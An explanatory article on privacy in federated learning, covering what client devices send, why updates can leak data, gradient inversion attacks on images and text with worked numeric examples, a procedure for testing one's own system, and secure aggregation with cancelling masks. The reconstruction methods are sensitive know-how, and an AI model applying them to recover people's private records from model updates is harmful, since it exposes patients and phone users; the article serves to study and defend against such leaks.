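# Keeping private data on the user's device, in federated learning and at inference

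## What federated learning keeps on the device and what it sends

Federated learning is a method of training one machine-learning model on data that many devices or institutions hold, without copying the data to a central store. Each phone, hospital server or other machine trains the model on its own records and sends back only the resulting changes to the model. A coordinating server combines the changes and sends out the improved model, and the cycle repeats. The older practice is to upload all the data to a data centre and train there, which leaves whoever runs the data centre with a copy of what people typed or photographed. Researchers at Google introduced the term "federated learning" in 2016. Google later trained parts of its Android keyboard this way, Apple built its own system for Siri and the iPhone keyboard, and groups of hospitals and banks have applied the method to records that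 stay with each institution.

A similar problem arises after training, at inference, when a person asks the finished model a private question. In either setting, the assurance that "your data never leave your device" can be true of the raw records even though the device usually sends something computed from them. Judging the assurance requires knowing what the device sends.

A client is the device or institution that holds the private data. An update is what a client sends after training locally. A cohort is the group of clients whose updates the server combines in one round.

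### The principle of 2016

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, proposed that each client keep its training examples and send only an update to the current model. They described this as an application of data minimisation, or "focused collection", a principle from a 2012 White House report on consumer privacy that says to collect only what the purpose requires. Konečný, McMahan and colleagues (2016) noted in *Federated Optimization* that the server has no reason to keep an update after applying it, because the update serves to improve one particular version of the model.

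McMahan and colleagues considered federated learning best suited to tasks where data from real phones is better for training than any substitute in the data centre, and where ordinary use supplies the correct answers. For example, when a keyboard predicts the next word, the word the user then types is the correct answer. What people type also includes passwords and private messages, so it should not be copied to a server.

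*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) gave what became the usual definition, in which raw data stay with the client and clients send "focused updates intended for immediate aggregation". The word "intended" describes what the server is supposed to do with an update. The basic method gives clients no way to find out what the server actually did with it.

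### One round, with numbers

A model is a list of numbers called weights. The loss measures how wrong the model's prediction is on an example. The gradient gives the rate at which the loss rises as each weight increases, so a training step moves each weight slightly against its gradient. In federated averaging, an algorithm from McMahan and colleagues, clients take these steps locally and the server averages the resulting weights.

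*Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) describes how Google ran this on Android phones. A phone checks in with the server when it is idle, charging and on an unmetered network such as wi-fi. The server selects a few hundred phones from perhaps tens of thousands that have checked in, and tells the others when to try again. It typically selects 130% of the number it needs, because some phones drop out and others are slow. Each selected phone downloads the current model and a plan that specifies which stored examples to use and how many passes to make over them. The phone trains, uploads its update and clears its temporary files. If enough updates arrive in time, the server averages them into a new model; otherwise it abandons the round.

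Suppose the model has a single weight, w, which predicts how many hours a person sleeps in a night. If the person sleeps y hours, the loss is ½(w − y)², half the squared error used in linear regression. The gradient is w − y, which is positive when the prediction is too high. Over several nights, the average gradient is w minus the average number of hours slept. The server sends w = 8 to three phones. Each phone takes two steps, and at each step it subtracts half the average gradient on its own data from w, so the learning rate is ½.

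| Phone | Hours on recorded nights | Number of nights, n_k | w after step 1 | w after step 2, w_k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| B | 5, 6, 7 | 3 | 7 | 6.5 |
| C | 6, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8 | 6 | 7.5 | 7.25 |

Phone A begins with a gradient of 8 − 4 = 4 and moves to 8 − 0.5 × 4 = 6. There the gradient is 2, and the second step ends at 5. The server now takes the mean of the three results, weighting each by its share of the n = 10 nights:

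w = Σ (n_k / n) w_k = 0.1 × 5 + 0.3 × 6.5 + 0.6 × 7.25 = 6.8

The average of all ten nights is 6.4, so one round has covered three quarters of the distance from 8 to 6.4. A second round would reach 6.5. An unweighted mean of the three results would have been 6.25, because phone A's one bad night would have counted as much as phone C's six nights.

In Google's production version, the phones send changes to the model instead of whole models. Each phone multiplies its change by its number of examples and sends the product along with that number: −3 and 1 from phone A, −4.5 and 3 from phone B, and −4.5 and 6 from phone C. The server uses only the two totals, −12 and 10, to update the model. It divides −12 by 10 and moves the weight from 8 to 6.8, as before.

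Clients could also compute a single gradient and send it to the server, which would average the gradients and apply them. McMahan and colleagues used this method as the baseline for federated averaging, in which clients take extra local steps to reduce communication. In their largest experiment, they trained a next-word model on ten million public posts from a social network, treating each of more than 500,000 authors as a client and using 200 clients per round. The baseline needed 820 rounds to reach 10.5% accuracy, and federated averaging needed 35.

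Averaging the weights of separately trained networks can, a little surprisingly, produce a good model. When McMahan and colleagues averaged two digit-recognition networks, the result performed badly if the networks had started from different random weights, but did better on the full training set than either original network if they had started from the same weights. Federated averaging starts all the clients in each round from the same weights, which is probably why it works in practice, but there is no general guarantee that it will. Li, Talwalkar and colleagues (2019), in *Federated Learning*, point out that training can diverge when clients hold very different kinds of data.

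### Everything that reaches the server

Discussions of privacy usually concentrate on the update, but the device sends other data with it. The table draws mainly on Google's phone system, and a system with another design would have a somewhat different list.

| What the server receives or holds | What someone could learn from it |
|---|---|
| The update | Whatever training on this client's records did to the weights |
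| The number of examples | How heavily the person uses the application |
| Quality metrics from the client | How well or badly the model fits this client's records |
| Check-ins, start and finish times, drop-outs | When the device is idle, charging and on wi-fi |
| The name of the learning task for which the device volunteers | That the device runs a particular application |
| Phone model, system version, memory use, errors | What kind of device it is and how it is faring |
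| The combined model after every round, and the finished one | Traces of the whole cohort's data |

The time at which a phone checks in with the server can reveal something about its user. Bonawitz and colleagues saw four times as many phones taking part at the busiest hour as at the quietest, in a population mostly from the United States, because people charge their phones at night. McMahan and colleagues expected speakers of American and British English to plug in at different times, so the hour of a check-in can hint at the text on the phone. Training sessions also leave a record when the server doesn't use their results. In one population that Bonawitz and colleagues examined, 22% of sessions ended with the server rejecting an upload because the round had closed.

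To limit these side channels, Google lets phones take part without a user identity, relying instead on an Android check that the device and application are genuine. The activity logs contain no personally identifiable information, according to Bonawitz and colleagues. McMahan and colleagues noted that averaging updates does not require knowing who sent them, so clients could send theirs through an anonymising network such as Tor, or through a trusted intermediary that removes the identifying details. This would hide the sender's identity, but would not help if the contents of an update identified the person.

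The finished model is accessible to different people from everything else in the table. Few people can access the coordinating server, but Avent and colleagues note that a phone maker may install the final model on hundreds of millions of devices, where a skilled owner can take it apart. Engineers may also see intermediate versions from several training runs, and each client has access to the version it downloads. Protecting the updates in transit therefore does not protect any data the model has memorised.

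### Phone fleets and small groups of institutions

Avent and colleagues distinguish "cross-device" training, over up to ten billion phones or other devices, from "cross-silo" training among roughly 2 to 100 organisations. The protocol is much the same in both, but the privacy question differs.

Google's keyboard, Gboard, is the best-documented phone deployment. Bonawitz and colleagues report a next-word model of about 1.4 million weights that trained for 3,000 rounds over five days, on 600 million sentences from 1.5 million users. Its first suggestion was right 16.4% of the time, compared with 13.0% for a simpler model. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a Japanese keyboard model that trained on Google's older system for 3,000 rounds over 38 days, with a cohort of 6,500 phones. The server recorded 35.5 million available phones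 in that time, and 8.5 million of them contributed. Most of the others never received any work. A typical phone in such a fleet takes part rarely, if at all, and its update reflects one person's typing.

The Cancer AI Alliance is a current example of federated learning between institutions. It links four American cancer centres: Fred Hutch, Dana-Farber, Memorial Sloan Kettering and Johns Hopkins. Dana-Farber puts their combined data at more than a million patients. Fred Hutch (2026) describes one of the eight pilot projects, in which a Fred Hutch researcher is building a model to identify patients whose bone metastases warrant early radiation. He chooses a model structure using Fred Hutch's own data and then sends the model to the other centres. Each centre trains it on about 70% of its de-identified records and returns the weights and performance measures for merging, keeping the remaining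 30% to test the result.

Here the "device" is a hospital, which already holds the patients' records, and the promise is only that the records will not leave it. An update that summarises thousands of patients should, on average, reveal less about each of them than a phone's update reveals about its owner, though a patient with a rare cancer may still stand out. But the server can identify each hospital and can receive an update from it in every round, and adding together updates from four hospitals hides each one's contribution less well than adding together updates from 6,500 phones. Fred Hutch says that the approach works "without compromising patient privacy". The safeguards that it and Dana-Farber describe are a firewall and de-identifying the records beforehand, and neither limits what the returned weights may reveal.

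### Less information than the data, but which part?

The original argument for privacy relies on the data processing inequality, a theorem from information theory. Both 2016 papers use it to show that an update cannot contain more information than the examples the client computed it from, and both add that it will usually contain much less.

The first half is correct, and it is easy to see why. Let S be any fact about a person, D the data on their device and U the update. The device computes U from D and from the current model, which the server already has, perhaps with some random shuffling of the examples. So U can depend on S only by way of D, and it follows that

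I(S; U) ≤ I(S; D)

where I, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. No analysis of the update, however clever, can extract a fact about the person that was not in the data to begin with.

The second half, "much less", is a claim about what training usually does to data, and does not follow from the theorem. Konečný and colleagues supported it with the example of a phone full of video. They argued that much of the information must be lost, because the size of an update depends on the number of weights in the model and not on the size of the video collection. With text, the update can be larger than the raw data, as Bonawitz and colleagues concede for language models. The next-word model of McMahan and colleagues had 4,950,544 weights, and they allowed each client at most 5,000 words, which comes to nearly a thousand weights per word.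 This removes the most intuitive reason for believing "much less", but does not show that it is false, since a large update can still carry little information.

Even if updates always held far less information than the data, they could still reveal private details, because the inequality limits how much information survives, but not which information. In the sleep example, the server chose the starting weight, the learning rate and the number of steps, so it knows that each phone's change equals −0.75 × (8 − average night). Phone B's change of −1.5 gives an average of 6 hours, but the server can't recover the three separate nights from it. Phone A's change of −3 gives an average of 4 hours, and since phone A reported only one example, that is the exact length of its owner's night.

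McMahan and colleagues gave a more realistic case in a footnote. Their example is a model that has one weight for each word in the vocabulary and takes as input only which words appear in a message. For logistic regression, a common model of this type, the gradient on a message is the prediction error multiplied by the input, so the entry for any word that does not appear is exactly zero. The non-zero entries of the update then reveal which words the user has typed. The update loses word order and most of what the user was trying to say, but it still reveals the name of any medicine or person mentioned, which may well be the part the user wanted to keep private. McMahan and colleagues expected that it would be harder to extract private data from the sum of many gradients in a dense network, where every example affects most of the weights, but they allowed that attacks were still possible.

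The information argument is a good reason to choose federated learning over uploading everything. The update reveals no more than the data and often less, and the data centre does not accumulate a store of raw records that could be stolen. But the argument gives little help in deciding whether an update is safe to send. The inventors acknowledged this. Konečný and colleagues wrote that updates may still contain private information and that the coordinating server still requires some trust, and Avent and colleagues say that the basic method has no formal guarantee of privacy. Rebuilding a photograph or a sentence from an update is known as gradient inversion, and it takes experiments to find out how much an attacker can recover from a real network's update.

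### What kind of server, and what counts as private

How much trust the server requires depends on what its operator might do. An honest-but-curious server follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the messages it receives. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) describes this as an attacker who cannot deploy new code on the server but can store everything that arrives and analyse it later. Such an attacker can recover phone A's night of sleep.

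A dishonest server, which many papers call malicious, departs from the protocol. It might send clients a model altered to make their updates reveal more. *Setup Once, Secure Always* (2025) considers a server that gives different clients different model parameters and draws conclusions from the differences in what comes back. A dishonest server might also add crafted messages from fake clients to a sum, to isolate the contribution of the one real person among them.

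A defence that stops the first kind of server may fail against the second. Google, for example, promises to discard updates, and Bonawitz and colleagues describe servers that hold individual updates only in memory, so an intruder cannot later find a log of them. This protects against theft, but not against an operator who decides to start keeping a log, and the phone's owner would not know. Daly and colleagues write in 2026 that under the old system owners could, with substantial effort, inspect the code on their own phones, but could not verify what the server was running.

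In 2021 Bonawitz and colleagues set out principles for judging such systems as a whole, and the 2024 paper by Daly and colleagues lists four. One, transparency and control, means that users can find out what data a system uses and why, and can decide whether to take part. The first generation of federated learning, up to about 2020, offered little more than the choice to take part. Another principle, verifiability, means that users or outside auditors can check the privacy claims, which at that time was difficult for the code on the phone and impossible for the code on the server. One remedy is a trusted execution environment (TEE), hardware that isolates a program and its memory from the machine's operator and can produce signed evidence of which program it is running. Google has since redefined federated learning around these principles rather than where the computation happens, and its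 phones now upload encrypted training data to TEEs.

Anonymisation means that a released model should not change much depending on whether any particular person's data went into it. Basic federated averaging does not guarantee this. Differential privacy provides a guarantee by setting a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the distribution of a computation's released output. Engineers achieve it by capping each person's contribution and adding random noise.

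The remaining principle is minimisation, which federated learning was designed to satisfy. Every party in the system should hold no more than its task requires. Keeping the examples on the phone does much to achieve this, but the basic protocol still sends the server more than it needs. In the sleep example, the server needed only a total change of −12 and a total count of 10 to make the next model, but it received a separate change and count from every phone.

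## Testing what a single update reveals

In the sleep example, the server recovered the exact value for phone A's one night but only the average of phone B's three nights. That model had a single weight, whereas a real network has thousands or millions, and each one gives the server another equation about the data behind the update. In one common type of layer, an attacker can solve the equations with a single division. In other layers, the attacker has to search for data that would have produced the same update, and researchers disagree about how often the search succeeds against a system in ordinary use.

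### The exact leak in a fully connected layer

A fully connected layer computes each of its outputs by multiplying every input by a weight, adding up the products, and adding one more number, the bias:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

Let e, the error term, be the rate at which the loss rises as z rises. If w₁ goes up slightly, z goes up x₁ times as much. If b goes up slightly, z goes up by the same amount. The chain rule then gives

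gradient for w_j = e × x_j

gradient for b = e

The server receives both, and dividing the first by the second gives x_j, the client's input. This works whenever e is nonzero, even if the server doesn't know the correct answer or the loss.

If a client trains on one example with input (2, −1) and an error term of 0.5, the weight gradients are (1.0, −0.5) and the bias gradient is 0.5. Dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient gives (2, −1), which is the input. Suppose the batch also contains a second example, with input (0, 4) and error 0.25.

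| Examples in the batch | Weight gradients | Bias gradient | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, −1) with error 0.5 | (1.0, −0.5) | 0.5 | (2, −1) |
| (0, 4) with error 0.25 | (0, 1.0) | 0.25 | (0, 4) |
| Both together | (1.0, 0.5) | 0.75 | (1.33, 0.67) |

The combined ratio is a weighted average of the two inputs, so it matches neither. Two thirds of the weight is on (2, −1) because its error term was twice as large. Sending the mean of the two gradients instead of the sum would give the same ratio, since the factor of one half cancels.

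A batch of two is still not safe in general. Each output of a layer has its own error terms, and if the error on one example is zero at some output, the ratio there is exactly the other example. This is common in networks that use ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, because the error is zero wherever ReLU has set an output to zero. A dishonest server can also alter the weights to cause this.

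The last layer of a classifier leaks the label in a similar way. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the bias gradient for each class is the predicted probability, minus 1 if the class is correct. If a model gives three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the second is correct, the bias gradients are 0.7, −0.8 and 0.1, and the only negative one identifies the correct class. Labels can themselves be private, for example when they record what someone bought.

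The division recovers whatever enters the layer, which is the client's raw data only if the layer comes first. Most image models begin with convolutions, which apply the same few weights to every patch of the image, so the gradient sums contributions from all the patches. A fully connected layer near the end of such a model reveals only the activations that reach it. Du, Hu and colleagues (2024) conclude in *SoK*, a survey with new experiments, that a server that does not tamper with the model can use direct methods of this kind only on single images and shallow networks.

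### Searching for data that fits the gradient

Zhu, Liu and Han described a more general attack in *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019). The attacker knows the model, because the server distributed it. The attacker fills an image with random noise, computes the gradient that the model would produce on it, and measures how far this is from the gradient the client sent. Adjusting the pixels reduces the distance a little, and the attacker repeats this thousands of times. In symbols, the attacker looks for the image x and label y that minimise

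d(∇L(x, y), g*)

where g* is the client's gradient, ∇L(x, y) is the gradient of the loss on the guess, and d is a measure of distance. It is ordinary training turned around, with the weights fixed and the data changing.

Zhu and colleagues recovered small images in batches of up to eight. Their public code attacked LeNet, a shallow network with smooth sigmoid activations, as Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, point out. Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues extended the attack to deeper networks in *Inverting Gradients* (2020). They compared only the directions of the two gradients, using the cosine of the angle between them, and added a penalty for differences between neighbouring pixels:

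1 − cos(∇L(x, y), g*) + λ × TV(x)

TV, the total variation, is small for smooth pictures, so including it steers the search towards guesses that look like photographs rather than static. The number λ sets how much TV counts. The search recovered single photographs at the standard ImageNet size of 224 × 224 pixels, and a few recognisable pictures from a batch of 100 small ones.

Yin, Mallya and colleagues reported recovering pictures from batches of 8 to 48 ImageNet photographs in *See through Gradients* (2021). They relied on batch normalisation, a step in many image networks that rescales activations using their mean and variance over the current batch. An attacker who knows these statistics can reject guesses that would produce different values. Du and colleagues consider it a strong assumption that the attacker knows them, because clients need not send the statistics and can replace the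 layers that compute them.

The attack objective has hardly changed since 2019. According to Valadi and colleagues, later attacks on images improved mainly by making stronger assumptions, such as lower-resolution images, a simpler model or a generator already trained on pictures like the client's.

### Images are hard to recover from a realistic update

The early demonstrations affected real projects. Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart failure patients would be readmitted. In 2023 the Swedish data protection authority concluded that the weights from one provider might allow someone at the other to reconstruct patient information, and the project did not continue. The pilot's data were tables of records, whereas the most convincing attacks at the time were on images. Later experiments show that even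 with images, an attack's success depends heavily on the details of training.

One such detail is the number of local steps. Du and colleagues measured reconstructions with LPIPS, a perceptual distance that is zero for identical images, and regarded anything above 0.1 as unrecognisable. With four small pictures in the batch, a direct search scored 0.019 after one local step, 0.123 after two and 0.252 after eight. With eight pictures from another collection, the score stayed below 0.1 for two steps and reached 0.227 at eight. After several steps, the update is a sum of gradients computed at different weights, so an attacker who treats it as one gradient is matching the wrong quantity. Telling the attacker how the client had divided its data hardly helped. After ten small batches, the score was 0.143 with this knowledge and 0.145 without it.

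The search also failed on larger batches and higher-resolution images. Du and colleagues tried batches of 1 to 100 images and resolutions from 32 × 32 to 512 × 512, and the attacks worked well only below about 64 × 64 pixels and 30 images. They prove that if the data contain more numbers than the model has weights, some other data would produce the same gradient. That can't fully explain the failures, because a batch of 64 colour images at 128 × 128 pixels contains about 3.1 million numbers, and ResNet-18, the network in these tests, has more than 11 million weights. The gradient might still contain the information in a form that the search cannot use.

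The attacks' success also depended on the stage of training. When Du and colleagues attacked nine models repeatedly over 100 rounds, reconstruction worked mainly in the early rounds, while the models still fitted the data poorly. For one model, VGG-11, reconstruction stopped working after about 15 rounds. Some successful reconstructions still lacked important details. The attacks recovered the outline of a clock but not the time it showed, and the background of a sign but not the writing.

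Valadi and colleagues gave the attacker nearly every advantage, with one image per batch, one local step, known labels, and pictures chosen because they were easy to recover. The attack still mostly failed. Among five recent ImageNet classifiers at full resolution, it recovered recognisable structure only from Swin-T, and adding a second image to the batch reduced the result to noise. It recovered at most a faint trace of colour from the other four, SwinV2-T, ConvNeXt-T, MaxViT-T and ViT-B/16. It also failed on three object detectors, which find and label the things in a picture, when clients trained in the usual way.

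Switching batch normalisation from training mode to inference mode brought the leak back in some models. In training mode, batch normalisation uses the statistics of the current batch, while in inference mode it uses averages stored from earlier batches. When clients computed their updates in inference mode, the attack recovered faint but visible shapes from one of the detectors, YOLOv8-nano, and the standard version of ResNet-18 also became vulnerable. The other two detectors, RetinaNet and DETR, were not exposed. Valadi and colleagues think the mode matters because the scaling in training mode depends on the image the attacker is trying to recover, so every change to the attacker's guess disturbs everything else. In inference mode, the layer only multiplies and adds fixed numbers.

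The order of operations inside a network can have as much effect. In training mode, with batches of 16 small images, a version of ResNet-18 that normalises before each convolution leaked, while the version that normalises afterwards did not. When the researchers adapted Swin-T and SwinV2-T to small images by making the first layers shrink the picture less, both models' inputs became fully reconstructable.

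Sharing the normalisation statistics helps an attacking server because it can use them to calculate the mean of a client's latest batch. After each step, the client's stored average is usually nine tenths the old value and one tenth the new batch's mean. The server knows the old value because it sent it to the client. If the average moves from 2.0 to 2.3, the batch's mean was 10 × 2.3 − 9 × 2.0 = 5. Valadi and colleagues improved their reconstructions by using this batch mean instead of the updated average that earlier attacks had used.

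These results are good evidence that not every update can be turned back into a photograph, but they don't show that modern models are safe. Valadi and colleagues tried only one target image per setting and excluded attackers who have a model trained on similar pictures. In 2022 Hatamizadeh and colleagues used such a model to reconstruct full-size images from the gradients of vision transformers. Valadi and colleagues also say their conclusions should not be applied to medical imaging, which often uses small networks and low resolutions. Several of these researchers work for Scaleout Systems, a Swedish company that sells federated learning software, though they have published the attack code for others to check.

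### Text is easier, because the attacker can check each word

A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers called its embedding. The table of embeddings is part of the model, so the server has it. An attacker trying to recover text can therefore test perhaps 50,000 or 100,000 known embeddings to see which ones fit the update, whereas an attacker trying to recover an image has to search a vast number of possible combinations of pixel values.

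The test uses the fully connected layer. Current language models are transformers, which first pass the embeddings through fully connected layers. The gradient at each output is therefore a mixture of the embeddings of all the tokens in the batch, in proportions that differ between outputs.

Suppose that each embedding has three numbers and that the client's text has two tokens, with embeddings (2, −1, 1) and (0, 4, 2). At one output the error terms are 0.5 and 0.25, so the weight gradient is (1, 0.5, 1). At another they are 1 and −0.5, so the gradient is (2, −3, 0). Neither gradient is a token's embedding, but both lie in the plane that contains the two embeddings. The attacker can use them to work out the plane's equation, 3a + 2b − 4c = 0, and then test each token in the vocabulary. The client's tokens satisfy the equation, since 6 − 2 − 4 = 0 and 0 + 8 − 8 = 0. A token with embedding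 (1, 1, 1) gives 1, so it was not in the text.

This works only while the batch has fewer tokens than an embedding has numbers. Three unrelated tokens would fill the whole three-dimensional space, and every word in the vocabulary would pass. Real models have much larger embeddings, with 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2 and 4,096 in the six-billion-weight GPT-J. A gradient that fills only a few of the available dimensions is called low-rank. Engineers like low-rank gradients because they are easy to compress, but here they let the attacker rule out nearly every wrong word.

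Petrov, Dimitrov and colleagues based their 2024 attack, *DAGER*, on this test. It also recovers word order. In a model that writes from left to right, the activations for each token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the attacker can extend a sentence one token at a time and check each extension against the gradients of a later layer. McMahan and colleagues had described a simpler leak, in which the non-zero entries of an update show which words were used. That leak comes from training the embeddings. The newer attacks don't need it and work even when the embeddings are frozen.

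Four attacks published in 2026 go further. *SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) handles updates that mix many long texts. It ranks tokens by how well they fit the gradient, assembles the best into candidate sentences, and computes the gradient each sentence would produce. It then selects the small set of sentences whose gradients add up to the observed one. *FEDSPY-LLM* (Meerza, Wang and Liu, 2026) returns to the search of 2019 but penalises guesses that stray from the space the gradient allows, and works out the word order afterwards. *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) replaces DAGER's yes-or-no test with a distance to be minimised, which tolerates rounding errors better. *Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on clients that train only adapters, which are small layers added to a model whose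 other weights stay fixed.

The usual measure of success is ROUGE, which compares the recovered text with the original on a scale from 0 to 100. ROUGE-1 counts matching words, ROUGE-2 counts matching pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, allowing gaps.

| Attack | Model | Text | Sequences in the batch | Score |
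|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Li | GPT-J-6B | Film reviews of up to 512 tokens | 16 | ROUGE-L 76.4 |
| Meerza and colleagues | Llama-3.1 70B | Short sentences | 64 | ROUGE-1 69.1 |
| Meerza and colleagues | GPT-2 | Hospital notes | 16 | ROUGE-1 77.0 |
| Meerza and colleagues | GPT-2 | Hospital notes | 128 | ROUGE-1 20.2 |
| Kalikman and colleagues | EmbeddingGemma-300M | Wikipedia passages | Up to 16 | ROUGE-1 about 60 |
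| Chen and colleagues | GPT-2 Large, BERT and Qwen2.5-7B, adapters only | Short sentences and reviews | Up to 128 | ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 above 99 |

On the film reviews, DAGER scored 31.6 and Li and Li's attack scored 76.4. Sixteen reviews can contain up to 8,192 tokens, twice the number of dimensions in GPT-J, which leaves little information for an exact test, while a ranking can still use partial evidence. Li and Li label the same scores for smaller batches ROUGE-L in one table and ROUGE-2 in another, so it is unclear which measure the 76.4 is, though the gap between the attacks is large either way.

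The attacks can recover very specific details. In an example from Meerza and colleagues, the text reconstructed from a batch of four hospital notes showed that a newborn boy had been admitted to intensive care, and included his surname with one letter missing. The word "sepsis", the reason for his admission, was garbled.

Taking several local steps, which spoiled the reconstruction of images, had little effect on the reconstruction of text. Li and Li let a GPT-2 client make between 2 and 20 passes over short film reviews before sending its update, and the ROUGE-1 score of the reconstructed text fell only from 99.1 to 95.7. This is probably because language models are normally adapted with a small learning rate, so the weights barely move and the gradients at successive steps are mixtures of nearly the same vectors. A learning rate ten times smaller improved the reconstruction further.

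Two studies of attacks on adapters got very different results, probably because the adapters were in different places. When Meerza and colleagues attacked Llama-2 7B with four sentences in the batch, ROUGE-1 was 96.6 for an update to the full model, 55.7 for SLoRA, which trains pairs of small matrices, and 41.1 for a type of adapter. Chen and colleagues report nearly perfect recovery from adapters at batch sizes up to 128. They attack a design with an adapter directly after the embedding table, where its input is the raw embedding of each token, and they first use that adapter to list the words in the batch. They say their attack would not carry over directly to other ways of training a few weights. Sending a smaller update therefore doesn't protect the text by itself, because one small layer in the wrong place can expose it.

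In 2024 Du and colleagues judged that gradient inversion posed only a limited threat to language models, partly because the largest models train on batches of millions of tokens. That is still a fair point about training a large model from scratch, but it is much weaker when a phone or a clinic adapts an existing model to a few dozen private documents, which is the more usual reason to combine federated learning with a language model. The four attacks assume that the server sees a single client's update, and none of them shows that the server could do the same with the sum of updates from thousands of phones.

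People therefore disagree about the practical danger partly because they have different kinds of data in mind. With photographs and a modern network, an honest-but-curious server will probably fail to recover the images unless the client's batch is tiny or the set-up is unusual. With text and a transformer, it is safer to assume that the server can recover a good part of a small client's data until a test shows otherwise.

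### Testing your own system

Published results can't establish how much a single update reveals in a particular system, because a change as small as moving a normalisation layer can reverse them. The most useful test starts with conditions in which the attack should succeed, then changes one thing at a time towards the conditions of the real system.

| What to vary | Start with | Move towards |
|---|---|---|
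| Architecture | A model that leaks in published tests, such as GPT-2 for text or, for images, ResNet-18 with normalisation before each convolution | The exact model that clients will train, including any adapters |
| Normalisation | Inference mode | The mode that clients use |
| Stage of training | The first rounds | Later rounds |
| Batch size | 1 | 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, up to the clients' own |
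| Local steps | 1 | 2, 4, 8 and so on, up to the number in production |
| Attacker's knowledge | Labels, text lengths, training settings and normalisation statistics | Only what the server really has |

The first row checks whether the tester's attack works. If it fails on a model that others have broken, the code is wrong or the search is too weak, and later failures are not evidence of privacy. For text, the attack should be one from 2026. For images, it should include the total-variation penalty and, where clients send normalisation statistics, the corrected batch values. Attacking some layers separately can also help, as Du and colleagues got a better picture from one block of GoogLeNet, with 2.27% of the weights, than from the whole gradient.

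The test should use the batch size and number of local steps of the smallest clients rather than those of the average client. A phone with only one stored message trains on a batch of one, even if the configured batch size is larger. Each phone also sends its number of examples with its update, which the server can use to choose which phones to attack.

Du and colleagues rank what an attacker might know. The lowest level is what any server has: the model, the update, and the size and number of the examples. The next is general facts, such as the smoothness of photographs. Higher levels are a collection of similar data, the client's training settings, and its normalisation statistics, and the highest is the power to tamper with the model. The ranking needs adjusting for each system. Du and colleagues assume that the server usually doesn't know the training settings, but in Google's phone system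 the server writes the training plan, so an attacker there would know most of those settings from the start. Similarly, a hospital consortium will often know roughly what its members' data look like.

An attack should be judged by whether it recovers the private information. General similarity scores can mislead in both directions. In tests by Valadi and colleagues, recognisable images recovered from ResNet-18 scored 0.054 on a common measure where 1 is a perfect copy, while a result from ConvNeXt-T that showed only a vague colour scored 0.343. Recovered text can also score badly and still contain a patient's name. One practical method is to plant invented names, dates and account numbers in the test data and count how many the attack recovers. The test should cover many examples, and the worst case matters more than the mean.

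If the attack fails, the tester can start the search from a noisy copy of the true data to help find out why. This gives the attack far more help than a real attacker would have. If the search still returns only a slightly cleaner version of the starting point, the gradient is probably not supplying the missing detail. If it succeeds from the noisy copy but fails from random noise, the gradient contains the information and a better search might find it. Low numerical precision can also make the attack fail. For YOLOv8-nano, the quantity that the search minimises varied by only about one part in ten billion between noise and the true image, and the attack worked in double precision but collapsed to a uniform image in single precision.

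Valadi and colleagues also offer a check that takes less computation than a full attack. It moves in small steps along a straight line from random noise to the true image, and at each point compares the step towards the image with ten random steps of the same length. If a random step often reduces the mismatch more, the search has nothing to guide it. For YOLOv8-nano, a random step did better at 97% of the points in training mode and at none in inference mode, which agrees with the results of the full attacks. But ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-T passed the check on small images and still resisted the attack, so passing does not prove that a model leaks. At full ImageNet resolution, random steps never did better for any model, so the check could not tell resistant models from vulnerable ones.

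Even with these checks done, a failed attack is evidence only about one kind of attacker in the conditions tested, and does not show that the update is free of private information. Reconstruction is the hardest attack, and an update from which an attacker can't reconstruct a photograph may still reveal whether the client's records include a certain disease or a certain person. The tests also use a single update, while a hospital may send one every round, computed on the same patients.

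An attack's failure today is also weak evidence that next year's attacks will fail. Meerza and colleagues ran DAGER, the strongest attack of 2024, against GPT-2 with 64 film reviews in the batch, and it scored zero on every measure. Their own attack recovered more than a third of the words on the same task. A careful engineer who had tested with DAGER could reasonably have decided that batches of 64 were safe.

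## Hiding individual updates with secure aggregation

Testing can't prove that a single update is safe to send, but the server can train the model using only the cohort's totals. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that gives the server these totals while hiding each client's numbers from it. If the operator later logs every message the server receives, those messages will look random.

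The best-known protocol comes from Google. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov et al., 2016) outlined it, and *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov et al., 2017) gave the full version with proofs and timings.

### Masks that cancel

Suppose clients A, B and C have updates of 5, 9 and 2. They work modulo 100, adding or subtracting 100 until the result lies between 0 and 99. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, called a mask: 30 for A and B, 71 for A and C, and 48 for B and C. In each pair, the client whose letter comes first adds the mask to its update, and the other subtracts it.

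| Client | Update | Masks | Total | What the server sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | + 30 + 71 | 106 | 6 |
| B | 9 | − 30 + 48 | 27 | 27 |
| C | 2 | − 71 − 48 | −117 | 83 |

The server adds 6, 27 and 83 to get 116, which is 16 modulo 100. This equals the sum of the original updates, 5 + 9 + 2, because each mask is added once and subtracted once. The 6 from client A reveals nothing by itself, since A's masks are random and, for any update, some choice of masks would give 6.

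Real updates are long lists of fractions, so clients first scale the entries and round them to whole numbers. The modulus must be large enough that the true total never wraps around. Every entry needs its own mask, and exchanging a million random numbers with each of a thousand other phones would take far too much data. Each pair of clients therefore agrees on one short seed, and both expand it into the same long mask with a pseudorandom generator.

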